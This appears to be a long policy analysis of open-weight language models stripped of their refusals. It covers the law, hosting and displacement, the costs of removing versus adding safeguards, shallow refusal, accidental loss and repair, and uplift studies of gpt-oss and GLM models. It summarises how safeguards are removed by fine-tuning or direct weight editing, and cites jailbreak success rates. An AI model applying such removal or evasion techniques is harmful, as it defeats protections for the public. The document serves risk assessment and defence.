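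The AI Act also distinguishes a system from a model, which needs other parts, such as an interface, before people can use it. A web page on Hugging Face that undresses people in photographs looks like a system. A file of weights that does the same once somebody loads it into other software looks more like a model, so a court might decide that uploading the file doesn't violate the ban. Many of the deepfake models that Transformer found were small LoRA files of this kind.

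The UK drafted its offence more broadly in that respect. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, made it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool made or adapted for creating images of child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence was five years. The definition included any program and any information in electronic form, which would cover a file of weights. The government later added a way for authorised bodies to test whether AI models can produce such images, because testing them might otherwise be a crime.

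These laws are a poor template for banning all stripped language models. Security firms and researchers have legitimate uses for models that won't refuse, but nobody has a legitimate use for a program made to create images of child abuse. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act is a closer precedent. It makes it an offence to supply a tool intending it to be used for hacking, or believing that it is likely to be. That test would plainly cover someone who sells a stripped model to a ransomware gang. It would be harder to apply to someone who publishes one for everybody and says, perhaps honestly, that it is for research.

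### Would the models simply move elsewhere?

Hosting rules are of little use if every deleted model reappears on another site. The best evidence on this comes from Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which changed its policy in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. 404 Media used a list of the deletions from two researchers at the University of Zurich to trace about 5,000 of the models, roughly a tenth, to Hugging Face (*Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people*). Others may have gone to sites that nobody searched, and the tenth that reappeared may have included the most popular models. A public search tool also made the copies easy to find, so the deletions did little to stop a determined user.

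Copies of language models spread in the same way. On 29 November, Cornelißen found that one of the five harmful files Hugging Face had disabled was still available from Ollama, a service for running models at home. The file's page there showed 173 downloads.

Some people are preparing for hosts to become stricter. NPR reports that Weidmann is working to keep his removal tool available if sites such as Hugging Face take stripped models down. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises copies of open models that no one can remove, because users store them on their own computers and exchange them directly. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only archive that works the same way and gives members extra credit for sharing a model when only one copy exists. The archive listed 33 models on 30 November, 23 of them stripped.

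23 is tiny compared with the more than 6,000 on Hugging Face. But the original repositories for the archive's models were all still on Hugging Face and open to anyone, so almost nobody had a reason to join. The archive's size would be better evidence about displacement if Hugging Face had deleted the originals. The archive does show that a move would be technically easy, since every file in it matched the original exactly.

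Even so, deletion could reduce casual use. Anyone looking for a stripped model would have to find an obscure site, perhaps apply for membership, and risk downloading a trojan. This would deter someone acting on impulse more than a criminal gang, which could download an ordinary model and strip it instead. According to NPR, a removal tool can do that in a few minutes, so hosting rules can only modestly delay anyone willing to use one. They would cause more delay for people who need to rent a server to run the model, if server rental companies also faced rules.

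Hosts could achieve much of the benefit without deleting every stripped model. They could remove models that uploaders market for crime, along with any renamed copies, and ask people to identify themselves before downloading the most capable stripped models. Security researchers would keep their access, and fewer people would have a reason to move to the archives. Identity checks should start with large models, because small ones are easy to copy and checks on them would protect little.

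Fraud and computer intrusion are crimes whatever software the user chose, so prosecutors don't need a definition of a stripped model. They do need evidence, and a model that runs on a private computer sends no record of the conversation to a company. Investigators therefore usually have to start from the victim and trace the money or the attack. This can work against a fraudster who has to contact thousands of people and collect payments from them, but it is a weak defence against someone planning a single catastrophic attack, because the investigation would begin only after the victims had died.

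## Do the tools cut the cost of adding and removing safeguards equally?

The tools don't cut the two costs equally. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than training a safe and useful assistant, but most of the training cost goes into making the assistant useful. If a model has lost its refusals, a developer can restore them in minutes, about as long as it takes to remove them. Still, an attacker has less to check, and whoever changes a copy of the weights last decides how that copy behaves. General toolkits such as TRL and Unsloth lower both costs, but they probably save defenders more work than they save attackers, because attackers have cheaper alternatives.

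The cost of either job has four parts: data, computing, skill, and checking the result.

### Data and computing

Human judgement was a large expense in early alignment work. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reported collecting 1,418,091 human comparisons. For each one, a person wrote a prompt and chose the better of two answers. If each comparison took two minutes, the total would be about 47,000 hours of work. Meta also collected 27,540 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

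Developers can now start from data that others have published. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released a family of Allen Institute for AI models along with all the training data and code. *GAW-PO* (2026) tests a variant of preference optimisation on one of these models, using about 209,000 of the published preference pairs. That is 80% of the set, so the full set, which anyone can download, has roughly 261,000 pairs.

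Removing safeguards takes far fewer resources than adding them. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested removal with 51 examples for the safety research organisation FAR.AI. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the models without safeguards complied with up to 95%.

Meta therefore collected about 28,000 comparisons for every example in FAR.AI's test. This ratio is misleading because Meta used its comparisons to train a model to be helpful as well as safe, while FAR.AI only had to undo one behavior in a model that already followed instructions. An older public dataset from Anthropic is a somewhat better match because it deals only with harmlessness. *Llama 2* lists it at 43,966 comparisons, or about 860 for each of FAR.AI's examples. Safety comparisons are also an inefficient way to teach refusal. Annotators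 preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one in only 18% of Meta's safety comparisons. In the rest, both answers were safe or both were unsafe.

The gap narrows further when a developer only wants to strengthen a model's existing refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with two models that gave harmful answers to 6% and 7% of the requests in a standard test. Training on 256 safety examples brought both rates down to 0%. That is five times as many as FAR.AI used for removal, a modest difference next to 28,000.

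Computing costs show a similar pattern. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million, or $2 per GPU-hour (one processor running for an hour). Post-training took about nine of those days, partly because the team ran each stage several times to find good settings. If the whole cluster was busy throughout, those nine days cost about $440,000. According to *GAW-PO*, one full preference-training run on the 7-billion-parameter version takes about 40 GPU-hours, which would cost $80 at the same rate. The $440,000 also covers a bigger model, other kinds of training and a lot of trial and error, so a developer who follows a finished recipe pays far less than the team that developed it.

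In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) estimates that removing safeguards took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, and attributes the drop to better algorithms. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment that compromised an OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten harmful examples and less than $0.20.

At these prices, further savings matter much more to defenders. A toolkit that halves the computing bill saves an attacker ten cents on a twenty-cent removal, but it could save a team like Olmo's more than $200,000 on post-training. Unsloth's main selling points are speed and memory use, which help an attacker very little once a job takes minutes. They help mainly when they let a model fit on a graphics card the attacker already owns.

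### Skill and checking

Toolkits reduce the skill needed more than anything else, both to add safeguards and to remove them. A user who can prepare a data file and follow a manual no longer has to write training software. But toolkits can fail on the largest models. FAR.AI's toolkit could not remove safeguards from the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama on the eight processors available, so Dombrowski and colleagues had to write separate software for it. An attacker who wants the most capable open model may therefore still need an engineer.

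A defender also needs judgement to balance competing aims. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict, and a model trained too heavily for safety refuses harmless questions. Attackers face a trade-off too. In FAR.AI's test, removing safeguards by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though by less in larger models. But an attacker can accept a worse model if it answers the question he cares about, whereas a company would lose customers.

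The two sides differ most in what they have to check. A defender has to find out how a model responds to many kinds of request, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Suppose the model refuses all 330 requests in a test. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of harmful answers to similar requests could still be as high as 3/330, or about 0.9%. A service that receives a million such requests could give about 9,000 harmful answers. The test also doesn't measure how the model responds to other kinds of request.

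The results also vary by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless data, repeating each run five times and changing only the random seed, the number that determines the order of the data and other chance details. They then gave each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share fulfilled varied from 73% in one run to 82% in another. A company that tests only one run of each method could easily mistake a chance difference for a difference in safety.

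An attacker can skip all this. To check that the refusals are gone, he only has to ask his question and see whether the model answers. But he may not be able to tell whether the answer is correct, particularly in a subject he doesn't know.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that an alignment algorithm, given the opposite reward, removed the safeguards from 15 language models. We would expect this from the mathematics of preference optimisation, since the formulas work the same way whether the preferences are good or bad. But the mathematics doesn't explain why removing safeguards should take less effort than the original training. Researchers have offered several explanations, which may all be partly right.

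Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining. They treat training as a form of data compression, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. When a model has to compress two collections of text at once, the larger one dominates. They compare the result to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weaker spring further. In simplified form, a disturbance such as further fine-tuning moves the model away from each collection by an amount that satisfies

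$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

where $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ measure how much worse the model has become at predicting each. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger, the disturbance does 1,000 times as much damage to the alignment.

To test this, the team saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. On the safety dataset, the loss was between 0.3% and 17% lower. This gap is often small, and far smaller than the gap between 51 examples and a million. Training loss also doesn't measure cost in hours or dollars, and part of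 the difference may arise because the earlier versions' answers are easier to predict.

A second experiment gave models between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then a smaller number of bad ones. The models with more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining. If this holds for the largest models, refusals will become more fragile as models improve. But Ji and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, did not follow a model through its whole training because of the cost, and relied on an assumption about how the training data is distributed.

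Their account also has trouble explaining why a model stripped of its refusals still holds a conversation and follows instructions. The model learned those habits after pretraining too, from datasets that were tiny compared with the pretraining data. If dataset size were the whole explanation, removing the refusals should damage those habits just as much.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation that fits this better in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that refusal depends mostly on the first few words of an answer. Two aligned models began about 96% of their responses to harmful requests with stock phrases such as "I cannot". The researchers then made the pretrained versions of these models, which had no safety training, start each answer with an apology and a refusal. Harmful answers fell from 69% to 2% for one model and from 85%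 to 1% for the other. A model that has begun to refuse usually continues, because refusals in ordinary text do too.

Alignment training can appear successful after changing the model very little. Training examples don't usually show an assistant starting to answer a harmful request and then stopping, so the model doesn't learn to recover from a bad start. Fine-tuning also changes the probabilities of the first few words more than those of later ones. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88% after six updates to the weights.

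Their direct evidence comes from models of about 7 billion parameters, and later work qualifies their findings. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful content more clearly as a harmful answer gets longer, so the model can still detect the harm well past the first few words but doesn't act on it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow refusal as normal in current models, but presents a method for training a model to assess the request before answering, which spreads the effect of safety training over more of the response. Qi and colleagues also made refusals sturdier by training on examples that begin badly and then recover. Shallow refusal therefore results from common training practice, and developers can reduce it, although none of these methods prevents a determined person from changing the weights.

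The explanation covers only refusals, not knowledge that a developer has filtered out of the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology.

### Losing safeguards by accident

People also remove safeguards without meaning to. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples of general instructions, none of them refusals. Afterward, a version of Llama 3.1 that had given no harmful answers in testing gave them to 86% of harmful requests. Another version, which had received extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, still gave them to 60%.

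This experiment may overstate the risk for a careful user. The same 100 examples cut the standard Llama model's score on a broad knowledge test from 69% to 55%, a drop that a company would probably notice before releasing the model. But a Qwen model lost only about five points while its harmful answers rose from 7% to 64%, so a user who tested only for knowledge might well have accepted it.

Many toolkit users choose LoRA, which uses less compute than full fine-tuning. After training on 100 examples, the standard Llama model gave harmful answers 2% of the time with LoRA, compared with 75% with full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure had risen to 45%. Businesses often train on thousands of examples, so LoRA alone won't keep their models safe.

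Guo and colleagues trace the loss to the last layers of the model. After fine-tuning, refusals became about eleven times as sensitive to small changes in the final layer's weights, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive. When they copied the final layer's activity from the safe version of a model into the damaged one, they recovered 97% of its original preference for refusing. The damaged model could evidently still recognise a harmful request, but recognising it no longer led the model to refuse. The researchers studied two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and note that the largest models may behave differently.

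Choosing the training data carefully may reduce the problem but not eliminate it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on Ji and colleagues' theory and argues that the most damaging examples are those whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would have written. Consistent with this, Fraser and colleagues found that a model trained on its own answers to harmless questions became much less harmful than one trained on answers written by people. But when Guo and colleagues trained models on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, the models still gave harmful answers more than half the time.

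Changing the training method seems more promising. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the parts of a model that matter most for safety and freeze them while the rest adapts to a new task. The method reduced the average success rate of attacks from 54% with ordinary fine-tuning to 15%, which is still too high for many uses.

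Accidental loss of safeguards makes defence more expensive, and attackers face no equivalent expense. Every hospital or software company that adapts a model has to retest the model's refusals, even if the training data is harmless. General toolkits contribute to this harm most directly, because the people involved don't intend any misuse and would never look for a removal tool. Maintainers of libraries such as TRL and Axolotl could reduce it by making the libraries run a short safety test by default at the end of each job and warn the user if refusals have dropped.

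### Repairing a stripped model

A model that can still recognise harmful requests should be easy to retrain to refuse them, and several teams have found this to be true. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring harmful answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples had accidentally weakened the safeguards. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, they needed 50. Most of the models' other abilities held steady, although one repaired model lost more than 10 points on a reading test.

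Zhang and colleagues repaired models they had deliberately corrupted, using a single safety example and one to two minutes of computing. A Llama model that had given harmful answers to 95.5% of requests went back to giving none. The rate fell from 98.5% to 16.4% for a Mistral model and from 98.8% to 10.0% for a Qwen model, both slightly below their rates before the corruption. The models kept their scores on database queries, mathematics and summaries, but those tasks don't test whether a repaired model has begun to refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which could plausibly happen after training only on a refusal.

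An algorithm picked the single example from 256 candidates, and that search takes work. General refusals worked best. When the example was a refusal about one specific kind of harm, the repaired model still gave harmful answers up to 16% of the time. Even so, 10 or 20 general examples are easy to write, so data is hardly an obstacle to repair.

Other methods rely more on ordinary training or extra software. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning on 243,000 harmless examples partly undid the harm in models stripped of their safeguards. *HyperSafe* (2026) adds a small network that sends harmful requests to a refusal, without changing the model's weights. In models whose safeguards had been weakened by fine-tuning, it cut the rate of harmful answers from 19–31% to below 1%. Like any separate filter, it protects only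 people who choose to run it.

The table compares the amounts of data. The percentages come from different tests, so they show the size of each change but can't be used to rank the models.

| Task | Examples used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train a helpful and safe assistant (*Llama 2*) | 1,418,091 comparisons and 27,540 supervised examples | A complete assistant |
| Strengthen existing refusals (Guo and colleagues) | 256 | Harmful answers fell from 6–7% to 0% |
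| Remove refusals (Dombrowski and colleagues) | 51 | Compliance rose from typically under 5% to as much as 95% |
| Repair accidental damage (Guo and colleagues) | 10 to 50 | Harmful answers fell to 0% |
| Repair deliberate damage (Zhang and colleagues) | 1, chosen from 256 | Harmful answers fell from 95.5% to 0% in a Llama model |

On this evidence, repairing refusals is about as cheap as removing them, but repair is useful mainly after accidental loss and does almost nothing to stop deliberate misuse. A company can repair its own model after an accident, and a hosting site could repair a stripped model before passing it on. Neither can repair the copy on an attacker's computer, and the attacker has no reason to repair it himself.

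### How much of the saving comes from the toolkits

General toolkits are one of several developments that made safeguards easy to remove, and probably not the most important. Releasing a model's weights matters more, because anyone with some programming ability can then alter them, with or without TRL.

Toolkits such as TRL and Unsloth made LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method, easier to use, but the method is public and a competent programmer can implement it. Without these toolkits, fine-tuning would take more skill but still little computing power.

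Preference optimisation, which distinguishes alignment toolkits from other training software, contributes least to removing safeguards. FAR.AI's 51-example test used supervised fine-tuning, which is available in any general machine-learning library. Microsoft's result shows that alignment algorithms also work, but an attacker doesn't need them.

Someone removing safeguards may not need to train the model at all. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested a removal method that needed no training, used less computing than fine-tuning, and hardly affected the quality of the model's answers. NPR reported that most of the models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed were already made by this kind of direct editing. Defenders have no equally good substitute for training, because they need it to teach a model a hospital's report format or how to be polite in another language.

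### Calculating the uplift

The toolkit's own contribution is its uplift, which is the cost of doing a job without the tool minus the cost of doing it with the tool:

$$U = C_{\text{without}} - C_{\text{with}}$$

The first term has to be the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same result. Otherwise the calculation includes savings that the user could have had without the toolkit. If $U$ is negative, the user is better off ignoring the toolkit, and its uplift is effectively zero.

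No study appears to have measured this difference directly for alignment toolkits. The hours below are illustrative assumptions, and the result is an inference from the evidence on substitutes. The hours cover only skilled labour because computing costs too little to change the comparison much. A full preference-training run on a small model costs about $80, and a removal can cost less than a dollar.

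A hospital might want to adapt an open-weight model on its own machines while keeping the model's refusals intact. With a toolkit, its staff would spend 30 hours preparing data and training the model, and 20 hours checking it. Without one, they would also spend 150 hours writing and debugging software. A business with less need for privacy could instead pay a fine-tuning service, at a cost equal to 80 hours of work.

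An attacker who wants a model without refusals needs ten hours with a general toolkit. Without the toolkit, he needs only one hour if somebody has already removed the model's refusals or a purpose-built removal tool works on it. If the model is new and no removal tool supports it yet, he has to write his own training software, and the whole job takes him 50 hours. That is less than the hospital needs, because his software can be simpler and he does little checking.

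| User | Hours without the toolkit | Hours with it | Uplift in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with confidential data | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Business that can use a paid service | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Attacker with a removal tool or stripped model | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Attacker facing a new, unsupported model | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The exact figures matter less than the pattern, which is that the toolkit helps people most when they have no good substitute. At present, attackers usually have one. The toolkit saves the hospital more hours than it saves either attacker, but it cuts the work of the attacker facing a new model by a slightly larger share, 80% compared with the hospital's 75%. An AI coding assistant that could write the training software would reduce the toolkit's benefit to both.

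Counting hours saved also misses the effect on people who couldn't otherwise do the work. The fraudsters in the earlier example can follow a manual but can't write training software. If no stripped model were available, a toolkit would make the job possible for them, not just faster. The same is true of a small clinic with no programmers. Adding up hours would also treat an hour saved by a criminal as equal in importance to an hour saved by a clinic, which few people would accept.

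The last two rows of the table imply, awkwardly for policymakers, that restricting removal tools would strengthen the case for restricting general toolkits too. If governments succeeded in banning removal tools and clearing stripped models from the main hosting sites, many attackers would move from the third row to the fourth. They would need ten hours instead of one, but the uplift from general toolkits would rise from nothing to 40 hours. The case for restricting those toolkits is weak today largely because attackers have easier options.

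Researchers could replace these assumptions with measurements by giving people of similar skill the same model, letting half of them use a toolkit, and timing how long each group takes to add a safeguard and to remove one. The safeguard could be a harmless stand-in, such as a refusal to discuss cooking, so that nobody would have to produce a dangerous model.

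## How much a model without safeguards adds to the risk of harm

A person can remove a model's refusals for less than a dollar, but this adds to the risk of harm only if the model then gives dangerous help that the person couldn't easily get elsewhere. On the evidence so far, the added risk was small for the open models of 2025. It has since grown in cybersecurity, because open models can now build working attacks. But some of the most capable ones already refuse so little that removing their safeguards adds less risk than one would expect from their abilities.

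### FAR.AI's safety-gap measure

The safety gap is the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The direct way to measure it would be to ask a model dangerous questions and have experts check the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help attackers. They therefore measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied the two:

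$$E = A \times C, \qquad \text{safety gap} = E_{\text{stripped}} - E_{\text{released}}$$

$A$ is the model's accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 generally harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The team counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, even if it would have written a refusal, so that $A$ would measure knowledge rather than willingness to answer. $C$ is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The team used a language model to write 1,111 of these requests, 283 of them about biological weapons, and an automated grader to decide whether each response complied.

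In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Suppose both models comply with 4% of dangerous requests with their original safeguards and 95% after those safeguards are removed. These rates are within the ranges that Dombrowski and colleagues report, but they are not the measured figures for either model.

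| Model | Accuracy | $E$ as released | $E$ when stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The gap grows with size because larger models are more accurate. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, so the gap is roughly accuracy multiplied by the rise in compliance. If compliance rises by about the same amount at every size, the gap grows in proportion to accuracy. As released, most of the Llama models stayed below 0.05 whatever their size, because the larger ones also refused more reliably. A developer who tests only the released versions would therefore see no increase in danger with size. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which complied much more readily than the others even with its safeguards in place.

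Dombrowski and colleagues found the same widening in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They caution that two model families are too few to show that the pattern is general, and that neither family had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

The measure also makes small models look more capable than they are. With four options per question, a stripped model that guessed every answer would still score 0.25. A standard correction for guessing implies that the smallest Llama can answer about 40% of the questions without guessing and the largest about 80%, so the gap between them is wider than the table suggests. Even 40% may be too high, because of the longest-answer shortcut that O'Brien and colleagues found.

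Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on the harmless ones in the test. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overstates the danger if the model is less accurate on the dangerous ones. The measure also leaves out the decline in answer quality they found after removing safeguards by fine-tuning.

A wide gap between a model's performance with and without safeguards shows that its refusals block access to a lot of knowledge. The gap doesn't measure marginal risk, which requires a comparison with the other models an attacker could use.

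### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI made this comparison before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They assumed a much stronger attacker than someone with 51 training examples, one who has technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

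The team first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. For both, they used the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, and few attackers could match that software.

They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the model. Their benchmark for concern was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches that level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating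 known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level, but was already treating another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

In biology, removing gpt-oss's safeguards and retraining it greatly raised its score on one test, a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. On other tests, the altered version did less well. It beat o3 on only one of four internal tests, by a single point, and was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

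The altered model generally scored highest among the open models in biology, though often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on one of the protocol tests. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It clearly beat its open rivals on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, but gpt-oss had also beaten them before the hostile training, so that lead did not come from removing safeguards.

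The hostile training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. The original model had never refused any of the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on 264 hacking challenges raised its score on professional-level ones by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model mismanaged its time, used tools badly and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private machine, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

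According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even strong fine-tuning had not brought the model to the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but one design choice weakened the case for release. The team did not give rival open models the same hostile training, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Other choices may have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were fairly small, the agent software was simple, and the team didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

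Wallace and colleagues also raise the objection about baselines discussed earlier, so they recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They add that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues.

### Open models in 2026

The study is good evidence about the models of 2025, but open models have improved a lot since then, particularly at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how far open models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released in June 2026) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, still trail closed ones.

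The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could do to some that require more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute also tested models on longer attacks on simulated networks. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11, as far as Opus 4.5 got, a model almost seven months older. The institute used these two results to estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, the figure cited earlier.

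AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well on them might fail against a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. One long attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker with a limited budget could afford more attempts with the open models, especially V4-Pro.

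The lag also matters less than it seems if closed models suddenly improve. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking the institute had recorded, and it could not predict whether open models would match them.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close to doing so within five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic and found that it could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) on its own. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the scores. On known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded at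 4%, Mythos Preview at 6%, and GLM-5.2 at none.

An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 spend a day looking for flaws in a copy of a popular browser on an isolated machine, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had withheld Mythos Preview from general release as too dangerous, so it has an interest in showing that open rivals are dangerous too. But other testers have reached similar conclusions. Fasano and colleagues note that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm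 Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. One success in several attempts is less useful, though, to an intruder who has to avoid detection.

GLM-5.3 would therefore probably have failed the comparison that gpt-oss passed in 2025, at least in cybersecurity, because it advanced what anyone can do with an open model. A later open model of the same ability would add much less risk, since attackers could keep using GLM-5.3.

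### Models that already comply

These results show what open models can do, but not how much people gain by removing their safeguards. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of them. Removing its safeguards would therefore have added nothing on those tasks, and by FAR.AI's formula its safety gap was zero. A small safety gap doesn't show that a model is safe, since the model may know little, or it may be capable and have hardly any safeguards to remove.

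US government testers found stronger safeguards than SaferAI did. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. These tricks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit without any openly malicious purpose. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

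The two sets of results are compatible, because SaferAI and CAISI probably asked for different things. Attacking software and testing it overlap so much that an attacker can ask for help without revealing his intent. Removing GLM-5.2's refusals would therefore be of little use to someone developing an exploit, though it would help someone who makes openly malicious requests and doesn't reword them, as he often could. Removing refusals probably adds more risk in biology, where GLM-5.2 did decline some requests. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

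The safeguards on GLM-5.3 did little better. Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, which is far more than for the small models discussed earlier but still well within a criminal gang's means. Most attackers wouldn't need to remove the safeguards if they could get the same help by repeatedly trying to get past them.

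For models like these, restricting alignment toolkits or removal tools would prevent very little misuse. Restrictions on removal would matter more for a model such as gpt-oss, which contains a good deal of biological knowledge and reliably refuses harmful requests in that field. If Chinese developers adopt stronger refusals, as American officials would like, removal tools will become more useful to attackers.

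### Test scores and practical help

A model without safeguards can give a correct answer that its user can't put into practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the best evidence on this, from a randomised trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together represent a common virology procedure. About half could use leading language models, and the others had only the internet.

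Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. People with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, but even that could be chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

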